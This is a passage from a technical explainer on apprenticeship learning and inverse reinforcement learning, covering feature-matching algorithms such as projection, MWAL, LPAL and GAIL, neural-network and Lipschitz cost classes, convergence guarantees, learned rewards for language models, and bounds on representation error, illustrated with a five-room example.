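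The starting policy can affect which behaviour the algorithm finds. Suppose the learner starts by always entering room B, while the original expert divides its visits equally between rooms A and D. The weights are then (½, −½), the planner picks room C, and the projection equals the expert's features, (½, ½). The algorithm stops with the B–C learner, which matches those features but never enters A or D.

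*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) showed that the projection algorithm is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the set is the polytope of all achievable feature expectations, which can have as many as A^S corners, one for each deterministic policy. That is usually too many to list, but the Frank–Wolfe method only has to find the best corner in a given direction, which is an ordinary planning problem.

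### Mixed policies

The learner achieves the features (0.65, 0.65), which no single room has, by entering room A in 65% of episodes and room D in the rest. This is a mixed policy, and the agent follows it in the same way as OAL's average policy. A mixed policy's feature expectations are the weighted average of those of its component policies.

The agent chooses a policy only once, at the start of each episode. Suppose one policy always walks left along a corridor and another always walks right. An agent that chooses between them at the start reaches one end or the other, while an agent that chooses again at every step wanders around the middle.

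Syed and colleagues prove that an ordinary policy can always replace the mixture. The learner averages the components' occupancy measures and takes the policy whose occupancy measure equals that average. In the middle of the corridor, the resulting policy picks a side at random. One step to the left, it always continues left, because only the left-walking policy ever goes there.

Abbeel and Ng also suggest letting a person inspect the listed policies and choose one. The feature expectations of any mixture can be matched by mixing at most k + 1 of its policies, so the person never has to examine more than k + 1. At least one of these policies does as well as the mixture under the true cost, but the algorithm can't tell which one. Inspection can also catch problems that feature expectations hide, such as a mixture that speeds on half its trips and crawls on the other half but has the same average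 speed as a steady driver.

### Abbeel and Ng's experiments

Abbeel and Ng's first test used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions called macrocells. Each macrocell had one feature, which recorded whether the agent was inside it. About one macrocell in ten carried a positive reward of random size. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of its actions failed and moved it at random. The expert followed the optimal policy.

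The experiments compared the learner with three simpler ones. The first copied the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere. The other two applied a single rule throughout each macrocell. One chose each action as often as the expert had chosen it there, and the other always took the expert's most common action there.

Abbeel and Ng's learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrated trajectories, far fewer than the others needed. The two macrocell rules did better than direct copying when demonstrations were scarce, but they never reached the expert's level, because one rule per macrocell can't describe the optimal policy. When Abbeel and Ng specified which macrocells had non-zero rewards, their learner needed even fewer trajectories.

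The test suited linear costs very well. The true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features the learner received, and the planner had the transition probabilities, which the simpler learners didn't use. The result therefore shows how much a correct list of features helps when the dynamics are known, but not how hard it is to find such a list.

The second test was a highway simulator in which the car always travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than the surrounding traffic. Five of the 15 features described the car's lane or its position off the road, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in the lane. One author demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations, and a person then picked one of the resulting policies.

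Each learned policy resembled the driving style it was trained on, and this held for all five styles, including the dangerous ones. In the "nice" style, both the demonstrator and the learner avoided collisions and spent 60% of the time in the right lane. In the "nasty" style, where the goal was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learner 13.3%. Their lane use matched less closely, with the demonstrator in the middle lane 47% of the time and the learner 32%. The test had no true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could judge success only by comparing behaviour.

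### Multiplicative weights

Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), uses the simplex. It starts with equal weights and, in terms of costs, repeats three steps:

1. Plan the best policy π for the current weights.
2. Compute its feature expectations Φ(π).
3. Multiply each weight by an exponential factor and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

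   w_i ∝ w_i · exp(η · [Φ_i(π) − Φ_i^E])

Here η is a step size. After T rounds, MWAL returns a mixed policy that gives each of the T planned policies probability 1/T.

Suppose the features are collisions, off-road driving and slowness, each with weight 1/3. The first policy's total is 0.5 above the expert's for collisions, 0.2 below it for off-road driving and equal to it for slowness. With η = 1, the new weights are about 0.48, 0.24 and 0.29, so the next planning problem penalises collisions more heavily. This update to the cost is the same kind that OAL uses for its policy.

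### Why k log k became log k

For episodes of H steps, the proven bounds on the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the expert are of these orders:

- Max-margin and projection: (k·H²/ε²) · log(k·H/ε)
- MWAL: (H²/ε²) · log k

The original papers use endless episodes with discount factor γ, and have 1/(1 − γ) in place of H. For k = 64 features, k·log k is about 266 and log k is about 4.

The factor k in the first bound comes from Euclidean distance. Each of k totals can differ by up to H, so two policies' feature expectations can be up to √k·H apart. Abbeel and Ng prove that one round multiplies the current distance to the expert, x, by at most √(kH²/(kH² + x²)). This multiplier is close to 1 when x is small compared with √k·H, so progress slows as Φ̄ approaches the expert, and it slows more when there are more features. Zahavy and colleagues removed the extra logarithm from the bound,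 but not the factor k.

MWAL has to find the feature on which the learner does worst. That feature's weight starts at 1/k, so it can grow at most k-fold. Growing k-fold by a constant factor each round takes a number of rounds proportional to log k.

Part of MWAL's gain comes from a weaker guarantee, which limits only the largest mismatch in any one feature. This is enough if the true weights lie in the simplex or, once the designer adds the negative of every feature, in the ℓ1 ball. To guarantee a Euclidean distance of ε, MWAL would have to bring every feature within ε/√k, which multiplies its bound by k and removes the advantage. But Abbeel and Ng assume weights in the ℓ1 ball, so the advantage holds under their own assumption.

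Halving ε roughly quadruples the bounds for all three algorithms. Zahavy and colleagues slowed this growth for the projection algorithm by adding "away steps", which take probability away from policies that were included in earlier rounds but are no longer useful in the mixture. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), though convergence still depends on the shape of the polytope and can be slow if that shape is unfavourable. In their tests on a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator, the version with away steps had a clear advantage.

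The theory doesn't always predict which algorithm will be faster in practice. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) gives max-margin a better theoretical rate than projection, but in Abbeel and Ng's grid the two were about equally fast, and projection was slightly faster.

### How known signs let the learner beat the expert

Because the ℓ2 ball allows both w and −w, feature matching ties the learner to the expert's level. The simplex leaves room for improvement.

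Syed and Schapire tested the difference in a three-lane driving simulator with features for collisions, off-road driving and speed. The "fast" expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions. The "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. They also ran MWAL without an expert by setting Φ^E to zero, which gives the best policy for the worst possible weights.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
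|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Given the bad driver's demonstrations, the projection algorithm reproduced the driver's faults exactly, while MWAL drove as well as it did with no demonstrations. The fast expert's demonstrations made MWAL less safe than having none. The true cost might depend on speed alone, in which case only a fast driver can do as well as the fast expert. MWAL therefore had to keep up with the expert, and it collided once every two seconds.

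If the designer counts a feature as bad when it actually lowers the true cost, the true weights lie outside the simplex and the guarantee no longer applies. Syed and Schapire advise including both a feature and its negative when the sign is uncertain. However, even one such pair stops the worst-case gap from falling below zero, because the learner can't have less of both the feature and its negative than the expert has.

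Junca and Leiva deal with poor experts differently. The designer supplies a rough guess at the whole cost function. The algorithm then searches for a cost, penalizing departures from the guess, and for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under that cost.

### Avoiding a planning problem in every round

In a large environment, even one of the planning problems that max-margin, projection and MWAL solve in every round can be too expensive.

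Syed and colleagues replaced the rounds with one linear program, called LPAL. When the cost weights lie in the simplex, the worst-case gap is the largest of k differences. LPAL searches for the occupancy measure that minimizes this largest difference, and includes the transition probabilities as linear constraints. On a 48 by 48 grid with one feature per cell, LPAL took 11 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's performance, while two versions of MWAL took 1,402 and 2,321 seconds.

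However, MWAL did better than LPAL when the expert was poor. Syed and colleagues built three driving experts, each as good as possible on one feature and mediocre on the others. No learner could beat such an expert on its best feature, so the best possible worst-case gap between learner and expert was zero, and many policies achieved it. Under randomly chosen weights, the expert that specialised in speed earned an average reward of 8.25, compared with 8.84 for LPAL's policy and 9.83 for MWAL's. The two algorithms have the same guarantee, but LPAL was worse at choosing among policies that were equally good in the worst case.

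LPAL still needs one variable for every state-action pair. Ho and colleagues avoid this by training a policy with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. For the ℓ2 ball, the worst weights are (Φ(π) − Φ^E)/‖Φ(π) − Φ^E‖. Their method estimates these weights from sampled trajectories before each small policy improvement. It is only guaranteed to find a local optimum, but on 64 by 64 grids with simplex weights, its policies performed at least 98% as well as LPAL's.

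Ho and colleagues also trained a neural network to drive from 610 sensor readings. They describe the result as human-like, though the numbers are mixed. The network averaged 148 km/h against the human's 158 when imitating an aggressive driver, but 110 against 150 when imitating an evasive one.

Kamoutsi and colleagues wanted stronger guarantees than a local optimum, so they keep the problem convex by working with occupancy measures, as LPAL does, but represent each one as a weighted sum of a few fixed tables. Such a sum may not be a valid occupancy measure, so they penalize negative entries and visits that are inconsistent with the transition probabilities. Each update estimates the penalty's gradient from one randomly chosen state–action pair and one randomly chosen state. The number of updates needed depends on the number of tables, not directly on the number of states. The guarantee is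 relative only to policies that those tables can represent, and it weakens if the sampling probabilities are poorly matched to the tables.

All these methods need someone to supply the cost features. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, learn the features during training instead. They use the same formula for the worst weights, which lets them train the policy as a single reinforcement learning problem. Given one demonstration without action labels, their method scored 16% higher on average than competing methods across ten simulated control tasks. They expect features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour to be rich enough to express the expert's reward, but acknowledge that nobody can generally guarantee this without inside knowledge of that reward.

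## What do neural-network costs assume, and how are they trained?

A neural-network cost has the form c(s) = f(φ(s)), where a network computes the bounded function f. The designer still chooses the features in φ, but doesn't have to know how they combine, because the network learns useful combinations during training.

A network with two hidden units is enough for the five rooms. Write ReLU(x) for the larger of x and 0, a standard building block of neural networks (short for "rectified linear unit"). Then take

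c(φ) = ReLU(φ₁ + φ₂) − 2·ReLU(φ₁ + φ₂ − 1)

| Room | Features | ReLU(φ₁ + φ₂) | ReLU(φ₁ + φ₂ − 1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D, E | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cost is 1 when exactly one feature is on, and 0 otherwise. No linear cost can represent this. The features of rooms A and D add up to (1, 1), and so do those of rooms B and C, so any linear cost gives both pairs the same total. Here the total is 0 for A and D but 2 for B and C.

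The output is still a weighted sum of two quantities, with weights 1 and −2. If the designer had listed those two quantities as features, the linear class would include this cost. Training a network learns such features and their weights together.

### What the class still assumes

The network's inputs have to contain everything the cost depends on, as the example of rooms D and E showed. Its output also has to be bounded, as in any cost class, to keep the worst-case gap finite.

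Neural-network costs also involve assumptions about inputs that the demonstrations don't cover. For example, the function |φ₁ − φ₂| gives the same costs as the network above in all five rooms, and it also needs only two hidden units, since it equals ReLU(φ₁ − φ₂) + ReLU(φ₂ − φ₁). But in a new room with features (½, ½), the network above gives a cost of 1 and |φ₁ − φ₂| gives 0. Data from the five rooms can't distinguish the two functions, so the architecture, the starting weights and any penalties used in training determine which one the learned cost is closer to. Many of a network's assumptions are hidden in these choices, which makes them harder to see than the short list of features that defines a linear class.

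### Before GAIL

In 2011 Levine, Popović and Koltun replaced the linear reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which states with similar features tend to have similar rewards. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning models the expert as the most random policy that still matches the demonstrations' average features. In 2015 Wulfmeier and colleagues extended this method by using a deep network for the reward.

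According to *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), such maximum-entropy methods usually have two nested loops, and the inner loop must compute a precise new policy each time the outer loop changes the reward. This is feasible with tables but requires a lot of computation in large environments.

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, alternates between improving the policy and fitting the cost. Ho and Ermon note that it needs relatively little experience but works only when simple linear models, refitted during training, approximate the environment's dynamics well. Their own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also alternates but needs no model of the dynamics.

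### How GAIL works

GAIL trains two networks. One is the policy. The other is a discriminator, D, which takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The output is an estimate of how likely it is that the pair came from the learner and not from the expert. Each round has four steps:

1. **Collect experience.** The agent follows its current policy and records the states and actions.
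2. **Update the discriminator.** GAIL takes a gradient step that raises the average of log D over the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the expert's pairs.
3. **Read off a cost.** The cost of a pair is c(s, a) = log D(s, a). It is close to zero for pairs typical of the learner and strongly negative for pairs typical of the expert.
4. **Update the policy.** GAIL estimates each action's long-run cost by adding up these costs along the recorded trajectories. It then changes the policy to lower the expected cost, using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one step.

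Ho and Ermon use the limit in step 4 to keep noisy estimates from changing the policy too much. Shani and colleagues add that their theory requires stable policy updates because the cost keeps changing. TRPO adapts mirror descent, the method behind OAL's policy update.

Suppose the learner enters each of the five rooms with probability 0.2, and the discriminator receives only the two features. For each feature vector, the best possible output is the learner's frequency divided by the sum of the learner's and the expert's frequencies:

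| Rooms | Features | Learner | Expert | Best D | Cost, log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | −1.25 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| D and E | (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.81 |

The policy therefore moves away from rooms B and C, mostly towards room A. Rooms D and E become equally attractive, whereas OAL's table made room E costly. Once the learner enters room A in half its episodes and D or E in the other half, the best discriminator outputs ½ for all three rooms. Their costs are then equal, so changing the policy would not lower its expected cost, even if it always chooses E over D.

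This also means a successful run ends with a nearly flat cost, so we can learn little from it about what the expert wanted. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a later variant, restructures the discriminator to keep a usable reward.

GAIL needs few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment. To train a simulated humanoid to walk, Ho and Ermon ran 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state–action pairs each, or 75 million pairs in total. They expected training to be faster if the policy started as a behaviour clone. On one of their tasks, moving a simulated arm to a target, cloning did better than GAIL. With four demonstrations, the clone scored −11 on average and GAIL scored −67, compared with −4 for the expert. Rewarding randomness in the policy raised GAIL's score to −32.

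### How a penalty on costs chooses the distance

Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from a general result about penalties. Let c range over all possible tables, with no class to limit it, and subtract a convex penalty ψ(c) instead. GAIL uses a single occupancy measure for the whole episode, so the step index can go. With δ = d^π − d^E, the problem is

choose π to minimise max_c [ ⟨c, δ⟩ − ψ(c) ]

The inner maximum depends only on δ, so each penalty ψ defines its own measure of the mismatch between learner and expert, called the convex conjugate of ψ.

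For example, let ψ(c) be half the sum of the squared costs. Each entry then contributes the maximum over c of c·δ − ½c², where δ is the difference between the occupancy measures at that entry. The maximum is ½δ², reached at c = δ, so the learner minimises half the squared Euclidean distance between the occupancy measures.

If the penalty ψ(c) is zero for costs in a class C and infinite for all others, the maximum equals the worst-case gap over C, because no cost outside C can attain it. Apprenticeship learning with a fixed class is this special case, in which the penalty is a hard limit on which costs are allowed.

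GAIL's penalty allows any negative cost and averages a function g over the expert's visits:

ψ(c) = Σ d^E · g(c), where g(x) = −x − log(1 − eˣ) for x < 0

The function g is smallest at x = −log 2, where D = ½, and grows without limit as x approaches zero. The penalty therefore discourages high costs on the expert's own actions. Substituting it into the problem cancels the terms d^E · c and leaves

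max_c Σ [ d^π · c + d^E · log(1 − e^c) ]

Writing D = e^c turns this into the discriminator's objective:

max_D Σ [ d^π · log D + d^E · log(1 − D) ]

This is why GAIL uses log D as its cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives D = d^π / (d^π + d^E), the rule behind the five-room table. Putting that back, and writing m for the average of the two occupancy measures, gives

KL(d^π ‖ m) + KL(d^E ‖ m) − 2 log 2

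KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which OAL also uses in its policy update. The sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, though it is often defined as half this sum. It is zero only when the two measures are equal, and it reaches its maximum of 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 when they share no state-action pairs. For the learner that enters all five rooms equally often, it is 0.35 when measured on the features. Ho and Ermon show that the same derivation gives other divergences for other classification losses.

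They also prove that learning a penalised cost and then optimising a policy for it gives the same policy as minimising the conjugate directly, with the same bonus for randomness in both procedures. The proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) makes the same swap for an unrestricted set of costs. However, a real discriminator is a network of limited size, so its best objective value can fall short of the true maximum. When it does, GAIL underestimates the divergence, and the learner can seem closer to the expert than it is.

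### Lipschitz costs and the Wasserstein distance

Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness in continuous environments as the total variation distance. Suppose the expert always stops at position 0 on a line, and the learner always stops x metres away. The divergence is 1.39 for any x other than zero, so it doesn't shrink as the learner gets closer. In practice, a discriminator of limited size may give a value that changes smoothly with x, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

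A Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the cost may change per unit of change in the input, does provide a guarantee. If this limit, L, is 1 and costs are not otherwise restricted, the worst cost in the example is the distance from position 0. The gap is then x, so it shrinks steadily as the learner approaches the expert.

For general distributions, the worst-case gap over all 1-Lipschitz costs is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means probability multiplied by the distance it moves. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that when this distance is small, the two policies are nearly the same almost everywhere. With small networks, the gap can be small even when the policies differ noticeably, because the class contains too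 few costs to tell them apart.

If costs are limited to the range 0 to 1, the gap in the example becomes the smaller of L·x and 1, so it is flat again once the learner is more than 1/L metres away. A smaller L extends the distance over which the gap grows, but it also makes the gap smaller for small errors.

The Lipschitz condition also assumes that nearly identical states in the task have similar costs. This can be false in driving, where a car that passes one centimetre from another would collide if it were one centimetre closer. If the input is position, the true cost jumps between these two states, and a Lipschitz cost with a modest constant can't express that jump. The condition also depends on units. Recording distance in kilometres instead of metres makes the numerical distance between the states a thousand times smaller, so the same constant forces their costs closer together.

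### Why networks are harder to train

With linear costs, the gap is a linear function of the weights, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a poor solution. The gap is not linear in a neural network's weights, so training one comes with no such guarantee.

For example, exchanging the hidden units of the two-unit network above changes the order of its parameters but not the cost it computes, so both versions give the B–C learner a gap of 1. Averaging the two versions' parameters gives a network that computes −ReLU(φ₁ + φ₂ − ½). Its costs are −1.5 in room A, −0.5 in rooms B and C, and 0 in room D, so the gap drops to −0.5 − ½(−1.5 + 0) = 0.25.

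Training a cost network can stop at parameters that no small change improves, even though quite different parameters would reveal a larger gap. OAL's guarantee does not apply in this case, because it relies on the cost updates doing nearly as well as the best single cost in hindsight.

Clipping also causes a problem for networks. In a table, OAL clips a stored entry, and the next update starts from the clipped value. A network has no stored entry, so clipping applies only to its output. If the output for some state is 1.3, the clipped cost is 1, and it is still 1 if a small change in the parameters lowers the output to 1.29. The gradient from that state is therefore zero, so the state contributes nothing to training even if its cost should fall.

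Neural-network costs can also drift during training. A table update changes each entry separately and by a limited amount, but a network update changes parameters that all states share, so costs can shift even in states that were not in the latest batch of data. The policy then has to keep adapting to a cost that changes quickly.

### How OAL keeps network costs under control

Shani and colleagues built a neural version of OAL that trains the cost directly on the gap between learner and expert, without a discriminator. Its cost network has three hidden layers of 100 units. They used several measures to keep the costs bounded and stable.

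They penalise outputs far from zero, which discourages large costs without blocking gradients. They still clip the cost to between −10 and 10 before passing it to the policy, but this clipping is not part of the cost network's training.

They also penalise the network's slope. The method mixes a state–action pair from the learner with one from the expert,

x̃ = u · x_learner + (1 − u) · x_expert

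with u between 0 and 1, and pushes the length of the gradient of c at x̃ towards 1. This encourages the network to behave like a 1-Lipschitz function in the region between the two sets of data. It isn't a strict limit, because training checks the slope only at the sampled points.

When the policy learns only from fresh trajectories, the neural-network algorithm adds a third measure. Each cost update takes several gradient steps on an objective that penalizes moving away from the previous cost. This imitates the small mirror-descent step of the tabular algorithm. The version that reuses stored experience omits this measure.

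Shani and colleagues tested the slope penalty by varying its strength on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 sensor readings and six motors. The penalty made both OAL and GAIL more stable. They judged it important for OAL, but it may slow learning in GAIL. This evidence comes from a single task, though other researchers had already used the same penalty with GAIL. Other work on GAIL's instability includes *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) and *C-GAIL* (2024), which uses control theory to stabilise training.

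Another option is to train only part of the network. Chen and colleagues compared training every layer of a reward network with training only the last layer and leaving the first two at their random starting values. The second approach uses a linear class with random features. On three control tasks, full training gave slightly better results, but it tended to be unstable and took longer to converge.

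### What has been proved about convergence

Chen and colleagues proved that when only the last layer is trained, alternating updates to the policy and reward converge to a stationary point, where no small change to either one brings an improvement. That point may not be the best solution, because the objective is still non-convex in the policy's parameters.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, gave the first proof that GAIL with neural networks can reach a global optimum. After T rounds, the expected worst-case gap of the average policy is of order 1/√T, plus a term from any penalty on the reward. The proof needs these conditions:

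- The policy, the reward and the action values each use a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Training changes only the hidden layer's weights and keeps them within a fixed distance of their random starting values.
- There are finitely many actions, and the environment's transition probabilities have a linear structure in a very large set of features.
- In every round, the learner visits the expert's states and actions often enough that the ratio of the expert's frequencies to the learner's stays under control.
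- The visited states and actions are spread out, without too much probability concentrated in a thin slice of the input space.
- Gradient estimates have limited variance, and any penalty on the reward parameters is convex and changes at a limited rate.
- The number of hidden units grows at least in proportion to T⁶, and the number of samples per round in proportion to T.

The last condition is far from what is used in practice. Halving the gap takes four times as many rounds, and the theorem then requires networks 4,096 times as wide. These conditions are sufficient, so narrower networks may also converge, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

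The proof depends on the network being very wide. Each hidden unit's weights then barely move during training, so the set of active units for a given input hardly changes. This makes the output almost linear in the reward's weights, and the game's objective almost concave in them. The proof covers networks that behave like linear costs with very many random features. It gives little information about narrower networks that learn new features as they train, even though learning features is the main reason to use a network.

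The condition on the learner's visits is also strong. Shani and colleagues note that it assumes the learner can always reach every state the expert reaches, which removes the need to explore.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues' guarantee applies to the policy, while Zhang, Zeng and colleagues extended the theory to learning the reward. Their algorithm searches for the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely. It updates the policy and reward in a single loop, with the policy changing faster. They prove that it comes within ε of the best reward network in a number of steps of order 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256. This proof also uses one-hidden-layer networks and requires very large width. They leave networks of ordinary width to future work.

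In experiments with a single demonstration, the algorithm used reward networks with two layers of 64 units, which are far outside the theorem's conditions. It still scored 5,182 on a simulated walking task, compared with 5,344 for the expert and 1,023 for GAIL. On a hopping task it scored 3,263, below the 3,546 reported for IQ-Learn, a method that learns action values and derives the reward from them.

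*Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) covers learners that reuse data from earlier policies, and *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) studies pretraining the policy and the reward together. Zhou and colleagues obtained faster rates for regularised imitation in 2026, but they assumed convex reward classes, so the difficulty that networks create does not arise.

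### Learned rewards for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied these methods to language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrations are expert answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers corresponds to behaviour cloning.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts GAIL to step-by-step reasoning. A critic estimates the probability D that a token belongs to good reasoning, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). A critic that only separates expert text from model text tends to learn differences in style, so the paper changes the training data. The positive examples include the model's own solutions when the final answer agrees with the expert's, and the negative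 examples include expert solutions with inserted errors.

They tested three language models on three sets of questions. With the best of three reward schedules for each pairing of model and question set, the method beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. Results depended heavily on the schedule. On school mathematics problems, one model reached 85.8% when the critic scored only the last token, 78.8% when it scored every fifteenth token and 38.4% when it scored every token, compared with 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning.

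A critic of this kind can belong to either the linear or the neural class. In a standard token classifier, the reward log D − log(1 − D) is a weighted sum of the language model's internal features. If training changes only those weights, the reward is linear in fixed features. If training also changes the language model, the features change too, and the reward belongs to the neural class.

*Masked IRL* (2025) learns robot rewards from demonstrations and instructions worded like speech. It freezes a pretrained language encoder and trains the layers that combine the instruction with the robot's state, including a four-layer network that outputs the reward. The reward is therefore nonlinear in the fixed language features.

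In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the critic learns to reason before it compares the model's answer with the expert's, and reinforcement learning trains both the critic and the policy. This goes beyond fitting linear weights to fixed features, because training has to change the critic's reasoning.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning on tokens is equivalent to the objective of IQ-Learn. A fine-tuned model therefore already contains an implicit reward for each token, so the method needs no separate critic. Further reinforcement learning on that reward improved the model in head-to-head comparisons.

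*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) represents rewards as computer code instead of linear functions or neural networks. It uses a language model to write candidate reward functions and improves them through an evolutionary search against the demonstrations. A person can read and test the resulting code, which is much harder to do with a network's weights.

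## What happens when the true cost lies outside the class?

The guarantee behind the worst-case gap assumes that the true cost belongs to the class, but a designer can rarely be sure that it does. A small violation of this assumption has a limited effect. The representation error ε measures the violation as the largest difference, over states, between the true cost and the nearest cost in the class.

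### How much a small error can cost

Let c be the cost in the class nearest to the true cost c*, and let e = c* − c be what is left over. No entry of e exceeds ε in absolute value. The learner's true gap then splits into two parts:

⟨c*, d^π − d^E⟩ = ⟨c, d^π − d^E⟩ + ⟨e, d^π − d^E⟩

The first part is at most the worst-case gap G, because c is in the class. In the second part, the error can add at most ε per step to the learner's expected cost and take at most ε per step off the expert's. Over H steps this gives

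true gap ≤ G + 2εH

The five rooms meet this bound exactly. Suppose the true cost is 1 when exactly one feature is on, so it is 1 in rooms B and C and 0 in the others. Suppose also that the linear class has a constant feature, equal to 1 in every room. This feature cancels out of every gap, but it lets a linear cost shift up or down to fit the true cost.

Any linear cost gives rooms A and D the same total as rooms B and C, although the true totals are 0 and 2. To stay within less than 1/2 of the truth in every room, a linear cost would need a total below 1 for A and D and a total above 1 for B and C, which is impossible. A cost of 1/2 everywhere is off by exactly 1/2, so it is a best fit and ε = 1/2. Only one step carries a cost, so H = 1 and the bound is 0 + 2 × ½ × 1 = 1. The B–C learner has a linear gap of 0 and a true gap of 1. (Without the constant feature, the best fit would be off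 by 2/3, and the bound would be a needlessly loose 4/3.)

The bound is often pessimistic, because the error only matters where the learner and the expert behave differently. If T is the learner's gap under bounded tabular costs, which adds up the total variation distances over the steps, then

true gap ≤ G + 2εT

A learner whose visits differ from the expert's by 5% at each step therefore suffers at most 5% of the full penalty 2εH.

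Both classic papers on linear costs include a version of this result. Abbeel and Ng write the true reward as a weighted sum of features plus a residual, and state that the learner's extra shortfall is at most proportional to the largest residual. Syed and Schapire give the constant. Their guarantee for MWAL includes an error term of 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2εH with the discounted horizon 1/(1 − γ) in place of H. More planning rounds or demonstrations do not reduce this term. With γ = 0.99, the value in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, the term is 200 times the representation error. An error of 0.01 per state could then reduce the learner's total discounted reward by 2, out of a possible 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

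Assuming the wrong sign for a weight also creates representation error. Syed and Schapire's remedy is to list every feature together with its negative. They show that if the list also includes a feature that is always zero, the error is no larger than it would be under the ℓ1 ball.

### Wrong form and missing information

A linear class can miss the true cost because the cost depends on the features in a way that no weighted sum can express, or because the features omit something that affects the cost. The representation error can be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ.

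| True cost | ε, linear | ε, network | Learner with a linear gap of 0 | Its true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in rooms B and C, 0 elsewhere | 1/2 | 0 | B–C | 1 |
| 1 in room E, 0 elsewhere | 1/2 | 1/2 | A–E | 1/2 |

Using a neural-network cost removes the error in the first row. Adding the product φ₁φ₂ as a third feature also removes it, because the true cost, φ₁ + φ₂ − 2φ₁φ₂, is linear in the three features. A designer who suspects that two features interact can therefore keep a linear cost and add their product as a feature.

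No function of the two features can remove the error in the second row, because it must assign rooms D and E the same cost, and any single number is at least 1/2 away from 0 or from 1. In general, the representation error is at least half the largest difference in true cost between two states with identical features. A bigger network can approach this limit but not go below it.

The wrong form is also easier to detect. The expert's records contain only the feature vectors (1, 1) and (0, 0), while the B–C learner's contain only (1, 0) and (0, 1), so comparing the full vectors, not just their averages, reveals the difference. The A–E learner produces the same feature vectors as the expert, equally often, so finding its mistake requires looking at the rooms themselves.

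In a mild case of missing information, the standard observations for simulated robots leave out the robot's position along the track, which the simulator uses to calculate the reward. Xu, Li and Yu (2020) had to add the position before they could compute rewards in a learned copy of the simulator (*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*). The omission matters less for imitation because the observations include velocities.

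### Building the true cost out of several functions

A class may lack the true cost but contain functions that add up to it. Xu and colleagues handle this case by writing the true reward as a constant plus a weighted sum of functions from the class:

r = a₀ + a₁f₁ + … + a_nf_n

Their "compatible coefficient" is the smallest possible value of |a₁| + … + |a_n|. This is a total weight, although they describe it as the minimum number of functions needed to represent the reward. One function with a coefficient of 5 counts as much as five functions with coefficients of 1.

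Suppose the learner matches the expert to within G on every function in the class. The constant cancels, and at worst the remaining mismatches all add up in the same direction, so the true gap is at most the compatible coefficient times G. (The argument needs the class to contain the negative of each function too, since the worst-case gap otherwise limits mismatches in only one direction.)

Suppose the class contains only the functions ½·ReLU(φ₁ + φ₂) and ReLU(φ₁ + φ₂ − 1) and their negatives. The true cost "exactly one feature is on" is twice the first function minus twice the second, so its coefficient is 2 + 2 = 4. A learner that matches the expert to within 0.05 on both functions therefore differs from the expert by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 on the true cost. If the class also contained the two-unit network that computes the true cost, the coefficient would be 1 and the limit would be 0.05.

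This measure is much more useful for networks than for linear costs. A sum of linear costs is also linear, so for a linear class the coefficient can only correct for a limit on the size of the weights. If the true weight vector has length 3 and the class allows lengths up to 1, the coefficient is 3. If the true cost isn't linear in the features, no combination of costs in the class equals it, so the theorem doesn't apply. The measure also can't help with rooms D and E, because every function in the class assigns them the same cost.

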